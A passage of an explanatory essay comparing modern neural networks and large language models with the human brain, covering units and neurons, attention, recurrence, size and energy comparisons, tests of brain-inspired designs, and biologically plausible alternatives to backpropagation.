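# How modern neural networks differ from the human brain, and what calling them an "alien mind" establishes

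## What a brain is, what a neural network is, and which claims need testing

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It turns input numbers into output numbers, and a training procedure adjusts the settings until the outputs suit the task. Such networks run chatbots, translate text, recognise faces and play chess. The word "neural" dates from the 1940s, when researchers first wrote down simplified equations for nerve cells. The name has remained, though much of the engineering in the eighty years since has had little to do with nerve cells. People now say that these networks work like brains, and also that they are a kind of alien mind. Judging either description requires knowing roughly what brains and neural networks are.

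### Neurons and units

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). A neuron is a living cell with branching arms, called dendrites, that receive chemicals released by neighbouring cells. Some of these chemicals push the neuron towards firing, while others hold it back. If the push is strong enough, a sharp electrical pulse, the spike, runs down a long fibre called the axon and triggers the release of chemicals from its far end onto the next cells. The junction between two cells is a synapse, and much of what we call learning consists of synapses becoming stronger or weaker.

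The artificial counterpart of the neuron is the unit, and one line of algebra describes it completely:

y = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers and w is a list of weights, one per input. The expression w · x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b is another adjustable number that raises or lowers the total, and so works as a threshold. The function f is a simple nonlinear rule. A common choice, the rectifier, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

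Suppose a unit has inputs 1, 0.5 and 2, weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2. Adding the bias gives 0.7, which is positive, so the unit's output is 0.7. If the third weight changes from 0.3 to −0.3 and the inputs stay the same, the weighted sum falls to 0. Adding the bias gives −0.5, which is negative, so the output is 0. Training a network means making changes like this one to all its weights, and a large network has billions of them.

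A positive weight is meant to represent an excitatory synapse, and a negative weight an inhibitory one. The output corresponds to a firing rate, not a single spike. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) made this interpretation explicit for a pattern-recognising network that already used the rectifier. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The nonlinear function f makes the layers useful, because a stack of weighted sums alone would reduce to a single weighted sum.

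A unit is a step in a calculation, not a physical object. Ordinary chips carry out the calculation, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures of biological neurons". The artificial version keeps the weighted sum, the threshold and the adjustable connection.

### What the engineers borrowed

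The first neural network model had no adjustable connections. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) reasoned that because a neuron either fires or does not, its firing can be treated as a statement that is either true or false. A neuron that needs two active inputs to fire computes "A and B", one that needs only one computes "A or B", and an inhibitory input supplies "not". Their assumptions included that a single inhibitory signal prevents a neuron from firing and that the net's structure never changes. The second assumption rules out learning, but they showed that an imaginary fixed net could reproduce the behaviour of a net that learns. They cautioned that they did not consider this formal equivalence a factual explanation of the nervous system, a caveat that later users of the word "neural" have not always repeated.

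Ideas about learning came from psychology. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use and weaker without it. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, used Hebb's idea to design a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine". Its units added up excitatory and inhibitory signals and fired if the total reached a threshold. Many of the connections were random. Experience changed the strength of a unit's output, so that a stimulus that had once produced a response became more likely to produce it again. Rosenblatt thought that refining the logical models of the 1940s could never produce an account of biological intelligence. He also said he did not want to get caught up in the details of particular organisms, many of which were unknown.

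The closest borrowing concerns vision. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex. For hours, the spots of light and dark they showed the animal produced no response. Then, as they slid another dot into the instrument, a cell went off "like a machine gun", as Hubel put it (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research). Their work led to a distinction between simple and complex cells, which *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes. Most simple cells respond strongly to an edge or grating at a particular angle if its light and dark bands fall in the right places. Complex cells also prefer a particular angle but tolerate shifts in position.

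Fukushima turned this into an artificial network that alternates two kinds of layer. In the first kind, a sheet of units with identical weights detects the same small feature, each unit at its own spot in the image. In the second kind, a unit responds if any of a cluster of those detectors responds, so a small shift of the image doesn't change its response. After several such pairs of layers, the last units respond to a whole shape wherever it appears. The convolutional networks that later became standard for recognising images also arrange shared local detectors in a hierarchy.

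Even here the match to biology was loose, as Fukushima admitted. He wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form, since some connections skip a stage. His design depends on shared weights, but he wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses keep the matching patterns this requires. He included shared weights as a hypothesis about the brain, with only indirect evidence. Engineers then settled on backpropagation for training deep networks. This method computes how much each weight contributed to an error, and it was not directly based on neuroscience.

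### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict text. It handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the network receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program checks which token came next, computes how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous collection of text.

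To produce text, a program picks one of the probable tokens and adds it to the end of the passage. The network then processes the longer passage to predict the next token.

A network with only this training continues documents. If it is given a question, it may well produce more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further. In instruction training, they use the same prediction task on example conversations in which requests receive useful replies. In reinforcement training, the network generates answers, each answer receives a score, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from people's preferences, a second network that predicts those preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

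Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a design that came from machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) tested it on English–German and English–French. On the German task, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. That was more than two points above the best earlier systems. The reasons for preferring the design were translation quality and training time, not resemblance to the brain. If anything, the change was a move away from the brain. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, brain-inspired recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next, had seemed the way forward for language until the transformer displaced them. The same essay notes that "attention" in the 2017 paper's title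 does not mean what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by the word.

Neuroscience gave LLMs the weighted unit, the idea that knowledge is stored in the connections between units, and reinforcement learning, but the arrangement that made LLMs succeed came from elsewhere.

### Marr's three levels

Arguments about whether two systems are alike tend to go wrong because the parties compare different things. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) addressed this by separating three questions about any machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The questions are what problem the machine solves and why that one, what procedure it follows and how it represents its inputs, and what physical machinery carries out the procedure.

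The till's problem is addition, and Marr explained why it has to be. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The bill should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its charge. Together, these rules define addition but leave open how the till performs it.

Suppose one till works in ordinary decimal digits. To add 37 and 25, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and gets 62. A second till converts the prices to binary, adds 100101 and 011001 to get 111110, and converts that back to 62. A customer who sees only the receipts cannot tell the tills apart. But if each till has a fault that loses the first carry, the decimal till prints 52, ten short, and the binary till prints 60, two short. The customer can now tell that the tills use different methods. Marr made the same point about vision, that different procedures fail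 in different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Poggio rejected their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely because of this kind of evidence from experiments on human perception. They dropped the procedure they had proposed but kept their account of the problem.

The same procedure can also run on different machinery. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the decimal till, with neurons in place of transistors. McCulloch and Pitts had already proved something similar about their own nets. If one net realises a logical expression, indefinitely many differently wired nets realise it too. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.

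*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the three questions to LLMs. The problem is the best understood of the three, because people wrote the training objective. The procedure formed during training without anyone writing it, so researchers have to infer it. The paper treats the weights and units as the machinery. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes, little about the physical side is unknown, but it is hard to tell what any one of the billions of automatically tuned parameters is for, or what procedure they carry out together.

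Sources differ somewhat on where to draw the lines between levels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts a network's architecture as part of the procedure and reserves the bottom level for software and hardware such as graphics chips. The scheme that Ku and colleagues use is more convenient for comparing networks with brains, since it puts a network's units at the same level as neurons. The encyclopedia also reports an objection from philosophers who think the levels are not independent layers, only different abstractions from one integrated mechanism. That objection has some force, because Marr himself called the levels loosely coupled, and hardware does make some procedures easier to run than others. But because the coupling is loose, we can't infer a match at one level from a match at another.

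### Three different claims

"Inspired by the brain" is a historical claim that old papers can settle. It is true of convolutional networks and of the units in an LLM, but mostly false of the transformer. It also carries very little information about what a system is like today, since ordinary digital computers are brain-inspired in this historical sense too. The Transmitter points out that when John von Neumann set out the architecture of the modern digital computer in 1945, the only work he cited was McCulloch and Pitts's paper on nerve nets.

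The claim that a system "works like a brain" describes the system as it is now, and it is incomplete until somebody says in what respect the two are alike. In *It works like the brain. So?*, Cronin (2014) complained that the phrase was everywhere in AI journalism and marketing, and observed that a system can be like the brain in many ways, only a few of which will matter. People still make loose comparisons. *The human brain doesn’t learn, think or recall like an AI* (2025), an opinion piece in The Star by a cognitive neuroscience researcher, quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as saying that programming an AI is like programming a person. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that AI will eventually do everything people can because "the brain is a biological computer." Huang's remark is about how people give instructions to an AI, while Sutskever's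 is about what computers can achieve and could be true even if they used none of the brain's procedures.

Statements about whether neural networks resemble brains can sound contradictory, but they are often compatible once it is clear which features are being compared. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". In the same article, the neuroscientist Jenelle Feather called today's networks significantly more similar to parts of a real brain than any earlier models. Cobb was talking about wiring, while much of the evidence for Feather's view concerns activity. Networks that engineers built and trained to recognise images responded to pictures in ways similar to monkey brains, and the psychologist Katharina Dobs told The Transmitter that these were the first models able to predict neural responses. Yet according to the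 same article, nothing had required the networks to do the job the way a brain does. Conversely, two networks with identical architecture can solve different problems if one is trained on chess and the other on translation.

"Alien mind" is a harder claim because it asserts both that the system has, or is, a mind and that this mind differs from ours in some way that matters. Differences in wiring aren't enough to support it, since a cash register is also wired differently from a brain and nobody calls it an alien mind. Nor would a close match with brain recordings refute it, since two systems could represent the same picture in similar ways and still use that representation differently. Testing the claim requires a definition of "mind" and evidence about the system's procedures and behaviour. Ku and colleagues, for instance, call LLMs "new kinds of minds" but recommend studying them with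 the ordinary tools of human psychology, so they don't use "new" to mean beyond the reach of those methods.

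## Compare the parts: neurons, units and wiring

### Neurons and units

A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies one simple rule to the sum. One way to find out how much more a neuron does is to train an artificial network to imitate it and see how large the network has to be. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of excitatory neuron, from the cortex (the brain's outer sheet) of a rat. The simulation divides the dendrites into small compartments and gives each a dozen ion channels, the pores that let electric charge through the membrane. They sent random spikes to the simulated synapses, recorded the cell's voltage and spikes, and trained networks to predict both from the same input, one millisecond at a time.

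For comparison, they first imitated a much cruder model neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) was enough for this. They then searched thoroughly among ordinary fully connected networks and found none that fitted the pyramidal cell well. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment of the recent past, did fit once it had seven layers of 128 channels. Given one millisecond in which the simulated cell fired and another in which it didn't, this network gave the first a higher spike probability about 99% of the time.

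Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. Receptors are molecules on the receiving side of a synapse that respond to the arriving chemical. The current through an NMDA receptor also depends on the local voltage, which in turn depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses and their position on the dendrite. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, which gives inputs time to combine. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the simulation and kept the cell's other mechanisms, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units imitated the simplified cell just as well.

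An input of 1 with a weight of 0.3 adds 0.3 to a unit's total, whatever the other inputs are. On a dendrite, by contrast, two neighbouring synapses that are active together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, while two synapses on different branches may not.

Beniaguev and colleagues call their figure of seven layers an upper bound, since a smaller network might match the neuron equally well and their training might have missed it. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the fit was already close to its best at four layers, and Quanta Magazine gives a range of five to eight. The number also depends on what the network has to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes 2003 work in which Poirazi and Mel put the requirement for a pyramidal neuron at two layers or more, but the earlier studies of this kind predicted average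 firing rates, not the timing of each spike. Species also matters, as *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applied the method to simulated human cells and found them harder to imitate than rat cells at every network depth it tried.

All these numbers measure how hard a cell is to imitate, which is different from how much useful computation it does. Predicting the swirls in a fast stream would also take a large network, even though the stream isn't solving a problem. Random input widens the gap between the two measures, because it shows what the cell can do with arbitrary spikes rather than what it does with the spikes a rat's brain sends it. According to the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences' *In the Spotlight*, the imitation took roughly 600 to 900 units, and future work will have to determine how much of this capacity the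 brain uses. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest investigating this by trying to teach the simulated neuron a real task, such as recognising handwritten digits.

The pyramidal cell is also only one type among many. Neurons differ in shape, in the chemicals they release and in how they signal, and some pass electrical current directly to their neighbours. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs whose only function is to signal how far the body has stretched, firing faster as the stretch increases. Stone (2024) points out in *AI versus the human brain* that a typical unit's output depends only on its present inputs, while a neuron's voltage and firing also depend on inputs it received recently.

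The brain also has neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that spread widely and change how whole circuits behave over seconds to minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". Srikanth Ramaswamy's group is trying to find a way, and in preliminary work from 2024, networks learned better when the group gave their artificial neurons different firing rates. Some of the missing detail may therefore be useful to engineers, though this has to be shown for each feature.

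### Attention on three tokens

In a transformer, information moves between tokens through attention, which engineers write as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, which the network produces by multiplying each token's activations by three sets of trained weights. A row of Q is a query, which stands for the kind of information that would be useful at that position. A row of K is a key, which stands for the kind of information available there, and a row of V is a value, the information the position passes on. These descriptions are loose, since all three are lists of numbers shaped by training. The number d is the length of a query or key.

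In this example, the text is "The dog barked", each word is one token, d = 4 and the numbers are invented. The query for "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys are (0, 1, 0, 1) for "The", (1, 0, 2, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "barked". Multiplying the query by each key, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives scores of 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. Without this division, longer lists would tend to produce larger scores. The softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e ≈ 2.718 to the power of each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each result by their sum, 11.11, gives shares of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245.

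Suppose the values are (1, 1) for "The", (10, 0) for "dog" and (0, 10) for "barked". The output for "barked" is the mixture 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) = (6.74, 2.54). The verb's position now carries mostly information about the dog.

The other positions go through the same steps. An LLM blocks each token from using later ones, so "The" has only itself to draw on. If the query for "dog" is (0, 2, 0, 2), the full set of shares is:

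| Position | Share from "The" | Share from "dog" | Share from "barked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | blocked | blocked |
| dog | 0.881 | 0.119 | blocked |
| barked | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |

A real model does this many times in parallel in each layer, with much longer lists.

If "tree" replaces "dog" and its key is (0, 0, 0, 1), its score with "barked" is 0 and its share falls to 0.212. The trained weights haven't changed, yet the second word has about a third of its previous influence on the third. In most of a neural network, connection strengths stay fixed while the network runs, but in attention the activity itself sets them. The Transmitter calls this an awkward operation for neurons, because it requires multiplying one pattern of activity by another instead of by a set of synaptic strengths.

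### Feedback, recurrence and memory

The cortex is full of loops. Areas that process an image early send signals to later areas, which send signals back, so activity in an early area depends partly on what later areas have already processed. The loops stay active between stimuli. A transformer has no such return path within a single run. Its layers operate once each in a fixed order, so layer 40 can't change what layer 10 has done. After the last layer finishes, the model computes nothing until a program starts another run.

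The Transmitter illustrates this with the request "Wait 10 seconds before telling me the capital of Canada." ChatGPT could not comply without calling a separate program, because a transformer has no internal activity it could use to tell time. It attaches a position number to each token, which represents the order of the words but not how much time passes between them.

Memory also differs. A person can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once and remembers the earlier part of a conversation mostly as gist. A transformer has the whole text available as input, which The Transmitter describes as moving working memory outside the network. In practice, the computer also stores the key and value of every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this storage grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the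 number of comparisons during training grows with the square of the length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

To avoid this problem, some newer models replace part of the attention with a summary of fixed size that the network updates at each token. This brings back recurrence and is somewhat closer to what a brain must do. But a summary of limited size loses details, so Pan and colleagues combine the two methods, with three layers that update a summary for every layer that compares tokens exactly. The claim that LLMs have no recurrence is therefore true of the standard transformer but not of every current language model.

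A standard transformer is feedforward within a single run but recurrent over the whole process of writing, because each run reads the token that the previous run produced. A 50-layer network can perform at most 50 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it must produce a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of working before its answer, it can perform up to 50,000 layers' worth, and late steps can depend on the results of early ones.

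This loop is very narrow, though. Later runs can use stored keys and values, but only at the same layer or above. Only the chosen token travels from the top of the network back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, one choice carries fewer than 18 bits, whereas the loops in the cortex consist of enormous numbers of fibres active in parallel. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) regard this as a basic weakness. They argue that a transformer's fixed depth rules out long algorithms within one run, and they call written-out reasoning "a crutch". Their argument about depth is sound for a single run, but it applies much less to a model that can write thousands of tokens before it answers.

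### Could neurons compute attention?

Several groups have looked for a biological counterpart to attention. In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues developed a continuous-valued version of the Hopfield network, a 1980s model of memory in which a partial or noisy cue settles into the stored pattern it most resembles. They showed that one step of recall in their version has the same form as attention. The cue corresponds to the query and the stored patterns to the keys. In the example above, "barked" would be the cue and "dog" the memory it mainly retrieves.

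Whittington and colleagues connected transformers with the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. They changed how a transformer represents position, so that the network learned to update that representation from one step to the next. The resulting model was closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus. After training on spatial tasks, it developed activity patterns resembling those of grid cells and place cells, neurons that fire according to where an animal is. Kozachkov and colleagues showed how a circuit of neurons and astrocytes could in principle carry out attention, a transformer's core computation. Astrocytes are brain cells that are not neurons, and a single one can be in contact with a very large number of synapses. In the proposed circuit, the astrocyte helps supply the division that makes the attention weights add up to 1.

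These results weaken the claim that brain tissue could not compute attention. They don't show that it does, since very different mechanisms can compute the same formula. Whittington's group also changed the transformer to get the match, so its result doesn't automatically apply to the LLMs people use. Showing that the brain uses the operation would require evidence from the brain itself. For instance, if astrocytes supply the division, blocking their signals should disturb recall in a way that the theory predicts in advance and rival theories do not.

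### Counting connections and watts

People often compare brains and networks by size, but estimates of the number of synapses in the brain vary. Quanta Magazine gives 100 trillion, or roughly 1,200 per neuron, while Stone assumes about 7,000 per neuron and gets 600 trillion. Stone also suggests that the brain has about 300 times as many connections as the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. That would give GPT-4 about 2 trillion, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed.

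The larger problem is that such a ratio treats one synapse as one parameter. A parameter is a single number that stays the same while the model runs, whereas the effect of a synapse depends on its neighbours, its place on the dendrite and how recently it was active. On this view, a synapse corresponds to more than one parameter. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer imitation of a single rat neuron contained 9.2 million parameters. That number can't simply be multiplied by the brain's 86 billion neurons because, as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, only the input layer of their network corresponds to synapses that learning could change. The remaining layers describe the fixed behaviour of the cell.

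In other respects, a parameter can do more than a synapse. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so the weights that produced the query for "dog" also produced the query for "barked", whereas a brain can't reuse a synapse in another region. The connection of strength 0.665 between "dog" and "barked" has no parameter of its own, since the network calculates it afresh for each text. There is no agreed rate for converting between synapses and parameters, but any claim that a model has reached a given percentage of the brain's size relies on one. Stone himself doubts that ability depends only on size, and notes that a bee manages complex tasks with around 100,000 neurons.

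Energy comparisons have a similar problem. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 175 kilowatt-hours a year. Pan and colleagues report that they produced their two five-billion-parameter models, one for text and one that also handles images, in fewer than 7,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics chips. If each chip draws 400 watts, its rated maximum, that is about 2,800 kilowatt-hours, or what a brain uses in 16 years. This comparison makes the two look closer than they are, because Pan and colleagues converted existing transformers, chiefly Qwen3-4B, and the calculation leaves out the energy used to train those.

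Somebody could reply that a newborn's brain also starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Leo Kozachkov, who proposed the astrocyte account, raised this question with Quanta Magazine and asked whether the two could be fairly compared. One trained model can also answer millions of people, which spreads the resources used to train it over all of them, while a brain serves one person.

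The energy used to perform a particular task can be compared more cleanly, and it depends heavily on the hardware. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) attribute part of LLMs' power consumption to their being simulated on digital computers. A chip uses energy to represent numbers and move them around, whereas in a neuron the movement of charge is itself the computation.

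### Testing a "brain-inspired" label

Brains and networks differ in so many parts that engineers can always find another biological feature to add. To learn whether the feature does anything, they can run an ablation, which means removing it, leaving everything else alone and measuring how much performance drops. Beniaguev and colleagues did this to a simulated cell by removing its NMDA currents.

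The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of Wang and colleagues is a small network for solving puzzles, with 27 million parameters. Its design draws on three features of the brain: a hierarchy of areas, different speeds at different levels, and recurrent connections. In each cycle, a low-level module updates its state several times while the state of a high-level module stays fixed, and then the high-level module updates once. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as the planner and the fast one as the part that works out details. After some cycles the network produces an answer, and an outer loop can run the network again, up to 16 times.

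HRM's developers tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both language models from early 2025. The paper attracted a lot of attention, much of it for the brain-inspired design.

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests of HRM by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. With a single pass through the outer loop, the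 two performed equally well. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

The outer loop mattered much more. One extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The gain came mainly from the extra passes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass at test time.

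ARC Prize also found that most of the performance came from training on the demonstration pairs of the test puzzles, though the training data did not include the test answers. HRM receives a code number for each puzzle and can't use a number that wasn't in its training data. This seriously limits what we can conclude from the score about general reasoning, and the limitation has nothing to do with the brain.

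The biology may have contributed something. Recurrence is one of the three features that Wang and colleagues took from the brain, and the outer loop is a form of recurrence. But ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, an earlier design, already had both a refinement loop and a way of deciding when to stop. Ordinary numerical methods also commonly correct an answer repeatedly. The loop helps, but that is weak evidence that HRM works like a brain in particular.

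Later studies mostly agree about the two modules, though one result looks like evidence for the hierarchy. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model without the biological motivation, using a single network of about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. The model still kept two separate states, and when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged them, accuracy on difficult Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 71.9%.

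*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) offers an explanation. Its model has one state, in which each element is a running average of the network's outputs. Some elements copy the latest output, others move only about 2% of the way towards it at each step, and the network reads its answer from the slower half. With the same data, parameters and computation, this version beat the two-state model by 3.8 points on the Sudoku puzzles and matched it on mazes. So two modules are unnecessary, but a mixture of fast and slow elements seems to help, and different speeds were on Wang and colleagues' list. Glass and colleagues argue that the slow part works by preventing the network from memorising its training puzzles, which would be a quite different reason from the one that inspired the feature. In their tests, a plain single-state version got more than 99% of the training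 puzzles right but under 58% of the new ones.

The idea of a planner and a worker has less support. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, altered HRM's two states while it was running and measured the effect on its answers. On Sudoku, the slow state carried the developing solution, as one would expect of a planner. On mazes, the intermediate route was mainly in the fast state. Replacing that state with one from a different maze, from the fourth pass onwards, reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final pass. They also found that on Sudoku a simpler recurrent transformer with one state did slightly better than HRM, and networks that did not refine their answers did much worse. The value of the loop depends on the task, though. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise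 found a large advantage for looping models on Sudoku and mazes, but on ARC-AGI-1 its control without a loop was competitive. That study compared complete training recipes, so it can't isolate the loop's effect as cleanly as ARC Prize did.

Spiking language models are another test of the label. Each unit keeps an internal voltage that builds up with input and leaks away. The unit outputs a spike of 1 when the voltage crosses a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In principle this saves energy, because a chip can skip the zeros. Early results for language were poor. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that SpikeBERT, a 2023 model, scored 59.7% on a standard set of language tasks, nearly 20% below competitive models.

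The gap is now smaller, at least in models that use spikes sparingly. Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1*, trained a spiking model with 194 million parameters from scratch and compared it with a conventional model of similar size trained on the same data. About 90% of the outputs Liu sampled from the spiking model's input stage were zeros. The spiking model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options that remain for each next token, was 8.90 against 8.27 for the conventional model, or 7.7% worse. It was also slower, at 23 tokens a second against 92, and by Liu's rough estimate it used about three times as much energy per token, because Liu ran it on an ordinary graphics chip with software that multiplies by every zero instead of skipping it. This is one author's preprint about small models, and the two designs differ in other ways besides spiking.

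SpikingBrain2.0 comes closer to a proper ablation, because Pan and colleagues ran their converted model both with and without spikes. The spiking version performed 0.69% worse. Its neurons are much simplified, since realistic ones are hard to train at this scale, so the spikes mostly encode numbers that an ordinary network has already learned to produce. The model's large speed gains on long texts come from its changes to attention, not from the spikes. On a chip designed for them, the spikes would cut power use by nearly half compared with ordinary eight-bit arithmetic, but Pan and colleagues have so far shown this only in simulation.

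## Compare the learning: error signals, data and memory

A network does nothing useful until learning has set the strengths of its connections. Nearly every neural network in use today learns these strengths through backpropagation. Neuroscientists have looked for something like it in the brain for about forty years.

### Backpropagation on two weights

A chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no nonlinear function, can show how the method works and why it is hard to imagine in living tissue. The input is 1, the first weight (w1) is 0.5 and the second weight (w2) is 2. The hidden unit's value is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the target is 2, the error (output minus target) is 1 − 2 = −1.

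Training adjusts the weights to reduce half the squared error. For each weight, backpropagation computes a gradient, the rate at which that quantity changes as the weight increases. The hidden value is 0.5, so a small rise in w2 raises the output by half as much, and the gradient for w2 is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The input is 1, so a small rise in w1 raises the hidden value by the same amount, and multiplying by w2 doubles the effect on the output. The gradient for w1 is therefore −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. Both gradients are negative, so both weights should go up. If each rises by a tenth of its gradient's size, w1 becomes 0.7, w2 becomes 2.05, and the output rises from 1 to 1.435.

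In a deep network, the same calculation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, multiplying the error by each layer's weights. One backward pass gives the gradient for every weight, even if there are billions, and takes only a few times as much computation as producing the output.

The gradient for w1 includes the 2, which is the strength of the second connection, and that connection belongs to a different cell. A computer can look the number up, but a synapse has no known way to detect the strength of another synapse further along. A brain could have a separate return connection to carry the error back, but its strength would have to keep matching w2 as w2 changed. Stephen Grossberg raised this objection in 1987, and it became known as the weight transport problem. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that backpropagation, taken literally, required information to travel rapidly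 backwards along axons, which doesn't appear to happen in neurons. Timing is also a problem, because a network computes its output and its gradients in separate phases, whereas an animal has to keep seeing and moving while its brain learns.

### Learning without reading the weights

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent the error back through random weights that stayed fixed during training. If the return weight in the chain is 0.7, the first connection receives −0.7 instead of −2. Although this signal is the wrong size, it has the right sign, so w1 still increases, and after one step the output is about 1.17.

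With a return weight of −0.7, w1 starts off in the wrong direction. If the steps are very small, the output falls to about −1.5 before it rises, and training ends with w1 near −2.1 and w2 near −0.95, whose product is 2, so no error remains. This works because w2 is still updated using the true hidden value. Once w1 is negative, the hidden value is negative too, and that pushes w2 down until it has the same sign as the return weight. Lillicrap's group called the method feedback alignment because the forward weights come to agree with the feedback. It did about as well as backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits.

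In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap, tested feedback alignment and related methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and found that they performed far worse than backpropagation. Weight changes in a roughly correct direction seem to be enough to train a small network on an easy task, but not a deep network on a hard one.

But the return weights don't have to stay random. John Kolen and Jordan Pollack pointed out in 1994 that if a forward weight and its return weight receive the same changes, and both shrink slightly at each step, any initial difference between them fades. Weights of 2 and 0.7, for example, start 1.3 apart. With 1% shrinkage per step, the gap after 500 steps is under 0.01, even though neither weight is ever copied from the other. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues used this idea on ImageNet and came close to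 backpropagation's performance. So the weight transport problem, on its own, no longer rules out something like backpropagation in the brain. It is still unknown whether real pairs of connections change together in this way.

Predictive coding gets similar results in a different way. In these theories, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and special cells signal the mismatch. In the chain, the input is held at 1 and the output at the correct value, 2, while the hidden value h is free to move. The first weight gives a prediction of 0.5 for h, and the second gives a prediction of 2h for the output. The sum of the two squared mismatches is smallest when h = 0.9, which leaves a mismatch of 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the mismatch at its far end times the value at its near end, which is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for w1 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18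 for w2. Backpropagation would also increase both weights, but in the proportion 2 to 0.5. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that under certain conditions the two methods make nearly the same changes. Predictive coding has its own drawbacks. The activity needs time to settle, the mismatch cells have to exist, and the return connection must still match w2 for h to settle at the right value.

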